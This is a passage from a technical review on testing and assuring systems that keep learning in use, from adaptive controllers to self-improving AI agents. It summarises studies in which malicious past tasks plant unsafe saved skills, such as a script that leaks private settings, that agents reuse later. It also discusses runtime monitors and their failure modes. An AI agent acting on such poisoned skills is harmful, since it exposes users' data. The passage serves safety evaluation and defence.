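Across all versions of the tests, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the frozen copies failed 833 (24%). In 514 pairs only the learning agent failed, and in 242 only the frozen copy did. If learning had no effect and the search were neutral, these two numbers should be about equal.

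The 8-point difference therefore suggests that learning increased the failures. But the program was searching for this kind of result, and many attempts were revisions of the same test, so the difference may not reflect ordinary use. Das and colleagues also caution that their comparison can attribute a failure only to the learning process as a whole. To trace a failure to one saved tool, they would need a copy of the system that differed only in that tool.

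Learning did help the agents, which completed 47.2% of the tasks in the selected safety tests, compared with 35.7% for the frozen copies.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some of the past tasks are malicious in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. For example, a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard. Someone who later asks only for the standard scripts also gets the one that leaks the settings. Between tasks, the experiment kept only the agent's saved procedures, which the paper calls skills, so any lasting effect had to come through them.

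Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods:

- All 21 saved unsafe skills.
- 19 retrieved them in a new session with harmless requests.
- 15 caused harm in that session.

Frozen agents caused almost no harm in the new session. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in that session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The agents still learned in this control, so it separates the effect of bad experience from that of learning in general.

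In two of the combinations, early malicious tasks led to harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came late. This was because skills learned early had more later tasks to affect. Harm in the new session was similar either way, so a test given only at the end would have missed this difference.

### Repeating the history and changing its order

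Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested two published memory methods on web-browsing tasks. They ran each method three times from the beginning and compared it with an agent that had no memory. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than between runs without it. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with a method called ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough measure of variation, but the pattern suggests that learning added to the ordinary randomness.

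One cause resembles the path dependence of the two-option learner. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a travel distance with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a sphere. The evaluator occasionally accepted the answer, and the agent then saved the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula later.

The order of tasks had a larger effect. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points with the tasks in their original order, a gain that chance could explain. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the rate by 4.5 points. The original order begins with easier tasks, which gives the agent some reliable successes to learn from, but real users won't arrange their requests that way.

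Giving the memory system clearer information, including the scoring rules and any failed clicks, recovered 31% of the loss. The cause of the rest is unknown.

In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the history more closely. They first measured whether seeing one solved task helped a model with another. They then built sequences in which 70% of the intervening tasks were expected to help with a chosen task, and others in which 70% were expected to interfere with it. The agent attempted the chosen task repeatedly but couldn't learn from those attempts. They ran 50 sequences, five times each, for each type of history on each of two benchmarks.

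Memory did not help consistently. With mostly helpful histories, an agent called AutoSkill scored 73.93% on the sequences of programming tasks, compared with 70.18% without memory. On tool-use tasks it scored 42.38%, slightly below the 42.80% without memory.

Their measure of forgetting needs some care:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=3}^{n}\max(0,\;p_2 - p_i)$$

Here $p_2$ is the score on the chosen task after a short warm-up, $p_i$ is the score on a later attempt, and $n$ is the number of attempts. Because the formula counts declines and ignores gains, random variation alone produces some apparent forgetting. If each score came from a single run, a frozen agent that solved the task half the time by chance would show 25 points of apparent forgetting, and also 25 points on the matching measure of improvement.

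Subtracting forgetting from improvement removes this bias. On programming, a simple agent that looks up similar past tasks had a net loss of 5.3 points with helpful histories and 14.9 points with interfering ones. Some of its forgetting was therefore probably real, even when most of its experience should have helped.

The studies differ in how well they separate learning from chance.

| Study | Comparison without learning | Repeated whole histories | Varied order |
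|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Yes, for memory | One long history reported | None reported |
| Das and colleagues | Yes, in pairs | None reported | None reported |
| Mao and colleagues | Yes | None reported | Timing of malicious tasks |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | Three runs | Original order and two shuffles |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Five runs per sequence | Helpful and interfering histories |

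The two studies with repeated histories mainly measured whether agents completed their tasks, while the other three focused on safety. The evidence that learning makes performance vary from run to run is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much safety varies.

### Updating the weights during a task

Yang and colleagues note that continually updating a large model's weights is expensive and may erase earlier abilities, which is why many agents keep them frozen. If a system does update its weights during a task, a benchmark score from before release describes it at the start of every task if it discards the changes afterwards, but only at the start of the first task if it keeps them. Even a benchmark that allows updates may be a poor guide to longer work, because a system that makes 10 updates in a typical test might make 1,000 in a day-long task.

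The closest evidence comes from self-training experiments by Shao and colleagues, although the updates took place in a separate training process. In one method, a model invented coding problems and learned by solving them. The researchers trained two models this way for 200 steps and tested their safety every 10 steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually, and they report that safety could decline even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model trained by this method, further safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

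Regular testing would be more likely to catch this decline early than the sudden collapse of the customer-service agent. If a model updates itself during a task, the developer would have to copy its weights while it works and test the copy.

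## Restricting learning so that ordinary tests apply again

Developers can restrict a controller's learning so that their existing tests remain valid, since they can't test every state it might learn. They can freeze the controller before release, or let it learn offline and release each new version only after it passes a set of tests (gated updates). They can also limit how far or how fast it changes in use, or add a runtime monitor that hands control to a simpler, verified controller.

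| Restriction | What it restores | Cost in adaptation | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Reproducibility, and traceability to one tested version | No adaptation until the next release | The surroundings change |
| Gated updates | The same, for each version in turn | Every improvement arrives late | The tests miss a rare case or pass a bad version by chance |
| Update limits | Some isolation from past experience, since one verdict can cover every permitted learned state | Large or sudden changes are impossible | The limits are too wide, or a small change in the numbers greatly changes behaviour |
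| Runtime monitor | Isolation for safety, since the verdict no longer depends on what the controller has learned | Performance drops whenever the simpler controller takes over | The monitor reacts too late, or the simpler controller can't recover |

### Freezing before release

To freeze a controller, developers stop the learning, save the learned state, test that exact state and install it in every unit. If a unit fails later, investigators know which version was on board and can run it again.

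However, the plant can still change after the controller is frozen. Suppose engineers freeze the adaptive-gain controller from the discussion of isolation at $\theta = 0.5$, which is exactly right for a plant with $b = 2$. If wear raises $b$ by 2% a month, the output is about 8% too high after four months and just over 10% too high after five, so the system fails a requirement to stay within 10% during the fifth month. The controller would still pass the original test on the original rig, because the rig has not worn.

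Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, measured a much larger loss with an image classifier. They eventually aim to track aircraft on the decks of US Navy ships, but they used pictures of handwritten digits for this experiment. They trained a small network on digits tilted by up to 10 degrees. It identified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees, where guessing would give about 10%. The network learned from only 80 images, so a real product might perform better, but the result shows that a frozen model can pass a test just outside its training range and fail badly further out.

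A freeze can also be incomplete. Engineers may freeze a network's weights but forget a running average, an alarm threshold or a store of user notes that keeps changing. They can check by comparing all of the system's saved data from before a day of use with the data from after it.

The timing of the freeze also matters. If each toy heater learned for a week in its owner's home and then stopped learning, the manufacturer would have thousands of frozen controllers, none tested in its final state.

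### Releasing updates through a gate

With gated updates, developers run regression tests on each retrained candidate before releasing it, and keep the old version in case they need to restore it.

A candidate update needs more than a good average score to pass. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises that regression tests of a system that keeps learning cover its worst-case performance as well as its average. Suppose 99% of scenes are common and 1% are rare. An update cuts the error rate on common scenes from 2% to 1% but raises it on rare scenes from 5% to 50%. The average error rate falls from 2.03% to 1.49%, so a gate based on the average would approve the update.

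A version that fails too often can also pass by chance. If a gate runs 200 test cases and allows up to six failures, a version that fails 4% of the time will fail about eight cases on average, but it still has a 31% chance of passing. If the developers submit two such versions, there is a 52% chance that at least one passes. They can reduce this risk by running more cases and by keeping some that they never use during development.

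A gate can also operate inside the product. In the system that Goodman and colleagues built, each network had a reserved set of weights and an active set that retraining could change. The active set replaced the reserved set only if it met three conditions:

- A person approved the change, unless the operators had switched off this requirement.
- The new weights met the safety and performance standards.
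- The old weights no longer met those standards, or they were worse than the new ones and the operators had chosen to maximise performance.

Retraining extended the range of tilts the system could handle when the images changed slowly, but made little difference when they changed quickly. This suggests that gated learning can fall behind changes in its surroundings, though the evidence is limited. Each result averages only three runs, and speed may not have been the only difference, because the paper describes the fast change as 10 degrees a step and the slow change as 5 to 20.

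The system also had no correct labels for new images, so it could not measure its accuracy in use. It relied on confidence scores, which correlated with accuracy in the experiment. But it also added confidently labelled images to its training data, so the next version could learn from a confident mistake.

Another option is to let a system learn in use and test it afterwards. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) compare this to licensing drivers. A surveillance drone might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, then for strong winds or for ground with obstacles, and later for both together. After it had learned, engineers would repeat the regression tests and might widen or narrow the licence. If the drone had become less capable, they could reset it to its original state, although this would also erase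 anything useful it had learned. Engineers could test on a schedule or recall a drone when a monitor detected a growing mismatch with the intended behaviour, but until then the drone would be flying with untested behaviour.

How often should developers release a new version? A simple model shows the trade-off between an old version and a risky new one. Suppose each release causes $r$ incidents on average, and the monthly incident rate rises by $c$ for every month a version stays in use. With a release every $T$ months, the average number of incidents per month is

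$$\frac{cT}{2} + \frac{r}{T}$$

which is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2r/c}$. If $r$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.0005, the best interval is about 6.3 months. If the surroundings change four times as fast, it falls to about 3.2 months. In practice, developers rarely know $r$ or $c$ accurately, and the model assumes gradual change. It offers no help with a sudden event such as damage to a wing.

### Limiting the size, speed or range of updates

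Developers can let a controller learn continuously but restrict each update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(\theta_t + \operatorname{clip}(\Delta_t, -\delta, \delta),\; \theta_{\min},\; \theta_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change that the update rule computes, and clip replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. The inner clip limits the size of each update to $\delta$, and the outer clip keeps the learned state within a fixed range. Limiting the number of updates per hour then restricts how fast the learned state can change.

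Engineers can use a speed limit on learning to calculate how long a test result will remain valid. Suppose the toy heater starts at $\theta = 1$, has passed its tests at every value from 0.9 to 1.1, and can change $\theta$ by at most 0.01 an hour. The value can't leave the tested range in the first ten hours, so engineers have that long to check the heater. Without a range limit, $\theta$ could move by 1.68 in a week.

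A range limit does not expire in this way, but it can leave a permanent error. In the small room, where one unit of heat adds 2 degrees, the heater should eventually learn $\theta = 2$. If the limit holds its estimate at 1.1, it will always order about 3.64 units at 18 °C. That heat adds about 7.3 degrees while the room loses 2, so the room reaches about 23.3 °C instead of 20 °C.

Limits on learned numbers are most useful when the designers know how those numbers affect behaviour. In a neural network, many tiny changes can add up. If an output is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by its own weight, raising every weight by 0.001 raises the output by 10. Testing only the two ends of the permitted range isn't enough here either. The Department of Defense's February guidebook warns that standard test designs assume smooth behaviour between the tested points, so they tend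 to make a system with machine learning look more predictable than it is.

The limits also restrict adaptation most severely when the plant changes suddenly. A limit that stops a controller from learning from a brief sensor fault may also stop it from adapting to a damaged wing in time. The X-15's controller had the opposite problem because its permitted range was too wide for dense air.

### A monitor and a simpler controller

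Another approach lets the controller learn freely but restricts when it can act. As Belter and Głąbowski explain, the Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller with a simpler fallback safety controller that can take over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

Engineers first work out the recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$, which contains every state from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe. The monitor then leaves the learning controller in charge at state $x$ only if

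$$\operatorname{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

The left side contains every state the plant might reach within time $\tau$, whatever the learning controller does. The time $\tau$ must include the interval between checks, the time needed to make the decision and the time the fallback controller takes to have an effect.

For example, a delivery vehicle approaches an obstacle at speed $v$. Its learning controller can accelerate at up to $A$, and its fallback controller brakes at $B$. The monitor must hand over while the distance to the obstacle is still at least

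$$d_{\min} = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}A\tau^2 + \frac{(v + A\tau)^2}{2B}$$

The first two terms give the distance the vehicle may travel before the brakes act, and the last term gives its stopping distance. Suppose it travels at 10 metres a second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5.

| Situation | Delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instant handover, dry road | 0 s | 10.0 m |
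| Automatic handover, dry road | 0.5 s | 17.35 m |
| Automatic handover, wet road with half the braking | 0.5 s | 29.45 m |
| Handover to a person, dry road | 2 s | 43.6 m |

A monitor that waits until the obstacle is 10 metres away will detect the danger too late. If its sensors can't detect the obstacle until it is 15 metres away, no threshold will help at this speed, so the vehicle would have to stay below about 9.1 metres a second on a dry road.

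Early detection isn't enough if the fallback controller is weaker than the engineers assumed. If the monitor uses the dry-road distance of 17.35 metres on a wet road, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 7.8 metres a second. The engineers could always use the wet-road threshold, but the monitor would then interrupt the learning controller unnecessarily in dry weather. The fallback controller is usually frozen, so it can also become out of date.

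The calculation contains no learned state, so if the monitor, the brakes and the limit on acceleration work as assumed, the vehicle stops in time whatever the controller has learned. This is a strong form of isolation, but it covers only this collision. It doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will deliver anything, and it doesn't make the learning reproducible. Braking works here because a stationary vehicle is usually safe. An aircraft has no such state in the air, and one that is already spinning may be in a state from which no simple controller can recover it.

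The February guidebook lists what testers need to verify in such a system:

- The monitor can tell in real time when to trust the learning component.
- Switching in both directions is timely and reliable.
- The fallback works well enough in the situations where the system will actually use it.
- The components don't cause harmful behaviour when they interact.
- If a person is the fallback, fatigue, inattention or slow reactions don't prevent recovery.

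It also warns that adding a monitor can make failures harder to diagnose, because the tester must consider several components instead of one.

A case study in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests that these checks matter. In 2023, experts analysed an uncrewed aircraft with a neural-network controller between its mandatory safety reviews and its flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The limits meant to keep the aircraft in a safe flight condition were inadequate, some handovers between the person and the controller were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to the person might have been unsafe.

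A fallback can also hide a problem by handling it. Tate and colleagues describe a fault on the Boeing 787 in which packets of transponder data were misaligned. Developers had moved a check for misaligned packets into the software that dealt with them, but set no performance standard for that software. They also didn't monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Testers should therefore record how often a monitor intervenes and for how long, even if every intervention succeeds.

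Interventions can also cause the learning controller to learn the wrong thing. Suppose it accelerates towards the obstacle and the fallback controller stops the vehicle. If the update rule credits the safe stop to the command to accelerate, the learning controller may learn that accelerating is harmless. To avoid this, the system has to record which controller acted and account for that when learning from the result.

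A separate monitor for each controller may also miss conflicts between them. Belter and Głąbowski give the example of a telephone network in which one controller increases data traffic while another reduces the available resources to save energy. Together, these decisions can degrade the service even if each is reasonable alone. Some existing systems reverse the changes only after performance has fallen, which may be acceptable for a slow connection but not for a vehicle approaching an obstacle.

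### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act explicitly allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release. These include many systems used in recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

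Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). The initial assessment must also have covered those changes (European Commission, *Recital 128*).

This fits update limits well. A provider could declare that the heater's $\theta$ will stay between 0.9 and 1.1 and show how it performs throughout that range. It is less clear what the provider of a large neural network could declare. Describing only the update rule may not be enough, because the exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", and performance after learning also depends on the surroundings. The article doesn't specify how precise the prediction must be.

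Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. The article doesn't explicitly require a copy of every learned state, or enough data to replay a decision. A provider could therefore comply with a log that shows a change in behaviour without containing the information needed to explain it.

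Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. It also says that backup or fail-safe plans can help make a system robust, which leaves room for a runtime monitor. However, it sets no numerical limit for an acceptable loop and doesn't prescribe a test for detecting loops.

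These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

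### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future changes to an AI-enabled medical device when it authorises the device itself. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, this predetermined change control plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

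For example, a plan for software that detects an irregular heartbeat might allow retraining on data from new sensors, provided the retrained version still detects at least 95% of cases in a fixed test. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan. If a version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer should not release it.

In practice this is a gated update whose gate a regulator has approved. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals, so it doesn't limit manufacturers to one frozen version. But a device that learned after every patient would still need evidence that its changes stayed within the plan. The guidance gives manufacturers a way to submit that evidence, but it doesn't solve the technical problem of producing it for every possible learned state.

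### European aviation

European aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them. It addresses models that learn offline and are frozen when the agency approves them, and does not cover learning in operation.

Developers can still train a new version and seek approval for the change. The paper does not include an accepted way to show that a controller will remain safe while it learns in flight. This gap is not a permanent ban, and the paper is guidance, not binding law. But a company that wanted to certify such a controller would have to agree with the agency on most of the evidence from the beginning.

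Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for learning, but it does not directly permit an aircraft manufacturer to let a controller keep learning, because aircraft come mainly under separate aviation law.

### US defence testing

The US guidebooks of February and September 2025 allow for learning in use, but they advise testers rather than set conditions for approval. The February guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. The Department of Defense's September guidebook has a section on "dynamic learning", which it says is not yet widespread. It treats test results for such a system as a snapshot and recommends continued testing after the military accepts the system.

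Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change, but it could keep the vehicle off brown ground that it needs to cross. A system may also forget how to handle rare but important situations because it spends most of its time in ordinary ones.

For dynamic learning, the guidebook recommends methods such as continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime monitoring. It describes defining the boundary of safe operation for a monitor as a significant challenge. The guidebook recommends formal verification for other problems but doesn't list it for dynamic learning. This omission is notable because Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that engineers could not adequately test adaptive flight controllers without mathematical analysis. The guidebook also doesn't specify how much testing is enough or claim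 that its methods guarantee success.

The September guidebook is unusual in listing the absence of learning as a risk. An opponent may be able to exploit a system that always responds in the same way, and excessive testing may delay a useful capability. These are reasonable arguments against freezing every military system by default. But an opponent might also feed a learning system misleading experience, so a commander would need evidence about both risks before choosing between them.

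## Testing the learning process instead of one learned controller

A radio with frozen software can't learn to cope with a jamming signal that an opponent is using for the first time. If a system has to adapt during use, developers can leave the learning switched on and test how it learns.

### What the test judges

An ordinary test judges one controller with one learned state. A test of the learning process judges an update rule $U$, a starting state $\theta_0$ and a stated range of surroundings $\mathcal{E}$. It should support a claim of this form:

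$$\Pr\big[\text{a run of } U \text{ from } \theta_0 \text{, in surroundings drawn from } \mathcal{E}\text{, fails}\big] \le p$$

The tester has to choose $p$, decide how long a run lasts and define failure. They then don't need to know what output to expect after an unknown history. For example, a tester can require the toy heater to bring any room in the range to within 1 degree of the target in a day, and check this without predicting $\theta$.

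In *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026) argues for validating the learning process in electronic warfare systems, such as those that jam an opponent's radar or resist jamming. Opponents can use signals that nobody has recorded, and a rare radar mode may be lethal before the system has observed it several times. Haigh adds in a lecture abstract that these systems have to learn from a single observation, during the mission and without human supervision. The model in use therefore soon differs from the one that testers examined.

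Haigh also lists what to evaluate, including how fast the system learns, how much data it needs, how it handles surprises and how its performance changes over time. The slides contain no pass marks and no reported trials of the approach. Haigh suggests a design that should make testing easier, in which developers train a large network before the mission and then freeze all but its last layer.

Testers still need to examine individual learned states. Tate and colleagues recommend a baseline test with the learning switched off. For an engine that learns how temperature should affect its fuel mixture, they would test the engine at several levels of experience and directly test the algorithm that makes the adjustments. An engine might run well after a month of mild weather even though its algorithm would respond badly to frost.

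### Measures over whole runs

A final score leaves out most of what happens during learning. Four measures fill the gap.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Worst performance while learning | Lowest average over any short period of the run, such as an hour |
| Time to recover | Steps from a change in the plant until performance is acceptable again and stays so |
| Retention of old skills | A frozen copy's score on old tasks after new learning, divided by its score before |
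| Share of bad endings | Fraction of runs whose final policy falls below a stated standard |

The adaptive-gain controller from the discussion of isolation illustrates the first three. It corrects a single number after each step to hold a plant's output at 1, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose it has settled while controlling a plant with $b = 2$. Wear or damage then changes $b$ to 6, the controller settles again, and a repair returns $b$ to 2.

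| | $\gamma = 0.25$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output just after $b$ becomes 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Corrections until output is within 10% of target | 5 | 4 | Never |
| Output just after $b$ returns to 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Corrections until output is within 10% of target | 3 | 9 | 0 |

All three controllers would score perfectly before the damage. The frozen one retains its old skill completely but never recovers from the damage. The two learners forget the old setting, and the one that recovers faster after the damage recovers more slowly after the repair. A recovery time therefore means little unless the tester says which change it refers to.

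Testers should calculate each measure for every run before combining the runs. If ten heaters each fail for one hour, but at different times, their average performance never drops below nine-tenths of normal. Finding each heater's worst hour first and then averaging those hours gives zero. Averaging can also hide learners that settle on the worse option. Suppose 80% of learners choosing between two options settle on the one that gives a reward 60% of the time, and the rest settle on the one that gives a reward 50% of the time. On average, they are rewarded for 58% of their choices, although no individual learner settles at that rate.

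### Why the run is the sample

The steps of a run aren't separate tests, because what the controller learns in one step affects the steps after it. To estimate how often learning goes wrong, testers have to count runs rather than steps.

Suppose 20% of runs settle on the worse option. Ten independent runs will all miss this with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run, the tester needs 14. In general, if a fraction $p$ of runs fail, the number needed is the smallest $n$ for which

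$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

If none of $n$ runs fails, the same formula gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$. For 300 runs, this bound is about 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Allowing no failures also often rejects good learners. A learner that fails in 0.5% of runs meets a 1% requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure in 473 runs raises its chance of passing to 32%.

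One run of 30,000 steps gives no such bound. A greedy two-option learner may settle on one option within its first two tries, and the other 29,998 then give information only about that option. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) gives an even simpler example. A learner flips a coin at the start to choose between an option that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and it never changes its choice. Its expected reward is 0.5 per step, but every run averages either 1 or 0, so a single run is wrong by 0.5 however long it lasts.

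A long run can sometimes replace several shorter ones. When $b = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the effects of early differences on the adaptive-gain controller soon fade, so widely separated stretches of a run behave almost like separate runs, provided their disturbances are also independent. But the tester needs a proof or repeated runs to know that these effects fade, because a stuck learner looks just as steady.

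The runs also have to be independent. Three hundred simulations that share a random seed may be one run repeated 300 times, and 300 users who influence one another provide less evidence than 300 who don't. The bound applies only to the average failure rate over the tested range. If one home in 200 has a radiator on which a heater always fails, 300 randomly chosen homes have a 22% chance of including none of them. A claim of "at most 1%" would be true on average, even though the heater fails every time in those homes. To get the 1% bound for each of ten kinds of home, the tester needs about 3,000 runs.

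That many runs may be impractical outside a simulator. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reports, based on interviews at US electronic-warfare test facilities, that most tests are limited to a couple of thousand runs over a few weeks. If each kind of surroundings needs 300 runs, 2,000 runs would cover six kinds, and fewer if one learning history takes up several of the facility's runs. The centre recommends adaptive test design, in which testers use earlier results to choose the next test. This should find failures sooner, but if testers look where failures seem likely, the share of runs that fail no longer estimates the share that would fail in ordinary use.

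### Estimating a learner's performance from logs

Companies often have large logs from an earlier system and want to use them to judge a new one, but a log contains results only for the options the old system chose.

If the old system chose partly at random and recorded its probabilities, analysts can correct for how often it chose each option. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give the standard inverse-probability formula for the average result of option $w$:

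$$\hat{Q}(w) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{1}\{W_t = w\}}{e_t(w)}\,Y_t$$

Here $W_t$ is the option chosen at step $t$, $Y_t$ is the result, and $e_t(w)$ is the probability that the system would choose $w$ at that step. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the system chose $w$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose an app made 1,000 decisions, chose B with probability 0.1 each time, and B succeeded 60 times. Each success counts ten times, so the estimate is 600/1,000, or 60%.

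To judge a learner, analysts need the probability of a whole history, because each choice depends on earlier results. They therefore multiply the weights for all the steps:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_t(a_t)}{e_t(a_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new learner would have chosen the logged action $a_t$ after the same history. If the log records ten two-way choices made at random, only 1 history in 1,024 matches a given fixed sequence. Each matching history gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero, so a log of 10,000 histories contains about ten useful ones. With twenty choices, about one history in a million matches.

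Weighting can also change the learner. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a 2025 textbook, notes that if the log came from uniformly random choices among $K$ options, weighting expands the reward range from $[0, 1]$ to $[0, K]$. The book includes the task of modifying two standard learning algorithms to handle the wider range. A tester who made such changes would be evaluating the modified algorithms.

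Li and colleagues avoid these problems with replay evaluation. The evaluator goes through the log one event at a time and has the new learner choose an option. If the choice matches the log, the learner receives the logged result and updates itself. If not, the evaluator discards the event and leaves the learner unchanged. With two options, about half the events match, so ten learning steps need only about 20 logged events. In general, $T$ steps with $K$ options need about $K \times T$ events.

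Replay is so much more efficient because it can skip events. Skipping is valid only if each event comes independently from the same distribution, whatever the system did before, and the old system chose uniformly at random, or at least randomly with known probabilities. If those probabilities were unequal, the evaluator discards more events. Under these conditions, Li and colleagues prove that every history is exactly as likely in replay as in live use. One replay is still only one run, so analysts need several, each with separate data.

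Li and colleagues checked the method on Yahoo's front page. Their main log held about 40 million events, each with about 20 candidate articles, so roughly 2 million events would match a given recommender's choices. They also ran three learning recommenders both live and in replay. Because unrecorded editorial rules affected the live click rates, they compared the ratio of replayed to live clicks between recommenders. If replay affected all the recommenders alike, these ratios would rise and fall together with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 for one pair and 1.113 for another.

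They consider this a reliable basis for comparing recommenders. The second slope is less reassuring, because in another of their tests the algorithms' click rates differed from one to the next by only 4 or 5%. The live recommenders also updated themselves from a separate stream of random recommendations. The check therefore doesn't show how well replay works in practice for a learner that depends on data from its own choices.

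The conditions fail when an action changes the plant. An evaluator can't skip an hour of a heater's log, because the temperature in the next hour depends on what the heater did. *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier method that sorts logged steps by their starting state. When the simulated learner reaches a state, the evaluator draws a logged step that started there, and stops when none are left. If the observations are images or exact positions, almost no two are the same, so the evaluator soon runs out of matching steps. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a network to group similar observations into states.

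Tang and colleagues measured how long each simulation lasted and how far its learning curve departed from a real learner's. In a grid world with 25 squares, their method lasted 16 training rounds with an error of 0.203, close to the 17 rounds and 0.173 they got using the true states. Three cruder methods lasted 50 rounds but had errors between 1.148 and 1.514, so a simulation that never runs out of data may be accepting the wrong data. These results are preliminary, and the researchers caution that matching a learning curve doesn't prove that the underlying histories match.

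### Confidence intervals on data the learner collected

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an average. The usual justification assumes that the amount of data doesn't depend on the results. A learner breaks this assumption whenever it collects more data from options that look good.

Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a learner tries it a second time only if the first try succeeded. If the first try succeeds, the observed success rate over both tries is 0.75 on average. If it fails, the observed rate stays at 0. The expected estimate is therefore 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. The estimate is too low because the learner collects more data after a lucky first try, which tends to correct the error, but collects none after an unlucky one.

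Hadad and colleagues show the same bias in a larger simulation. Two identical options split the choices equally in the first half of each trial. In the second half, whichever looks better gets 90% of them. Even with a million observations in each trial, an option's average result is biased downwards.

Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias, but a single estimate can be far from the true rate. In the small example, suppose the learner makes the second try with probability 0.9 after a payment and 0.1 after a failure. If the first try fails and the learner still makes a second one that pays, that payment is weighted by 1/0.1 = 10, and the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for a rate that can't exceed 1. Over many repetitions the estimates average 0.5, the true rate, but they don't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals rely on.

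How badly the intervals fail depends on the learner. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) explains that ordinary intervals become valid in large samples if the learner is stable, meaning the number of times it tries each option stays close to a fixed number from run to run. The greedy two-option learner is far from stable, since it may try A once in one run and 999 times in another. Without stability, according to *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026), intervals may contain the true value less often than they should.

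This problem is worse when two options are equally good. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) discusses a proof for learners that usually choose the option that looks best and sometimes explore, and notes that it doesn't cover two identical options. Testers are likely to meet this case, because a new treatment that makes no difference is identical in effect to the old one.

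Even a stable learner leaves some bias. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analyse UCB1, which adds a bonus to each option's average and reduces the bonus as it tries the option more. For two equally good options whose results have a standard deviation of 1, their formula puts the bias after $T$ choices at about

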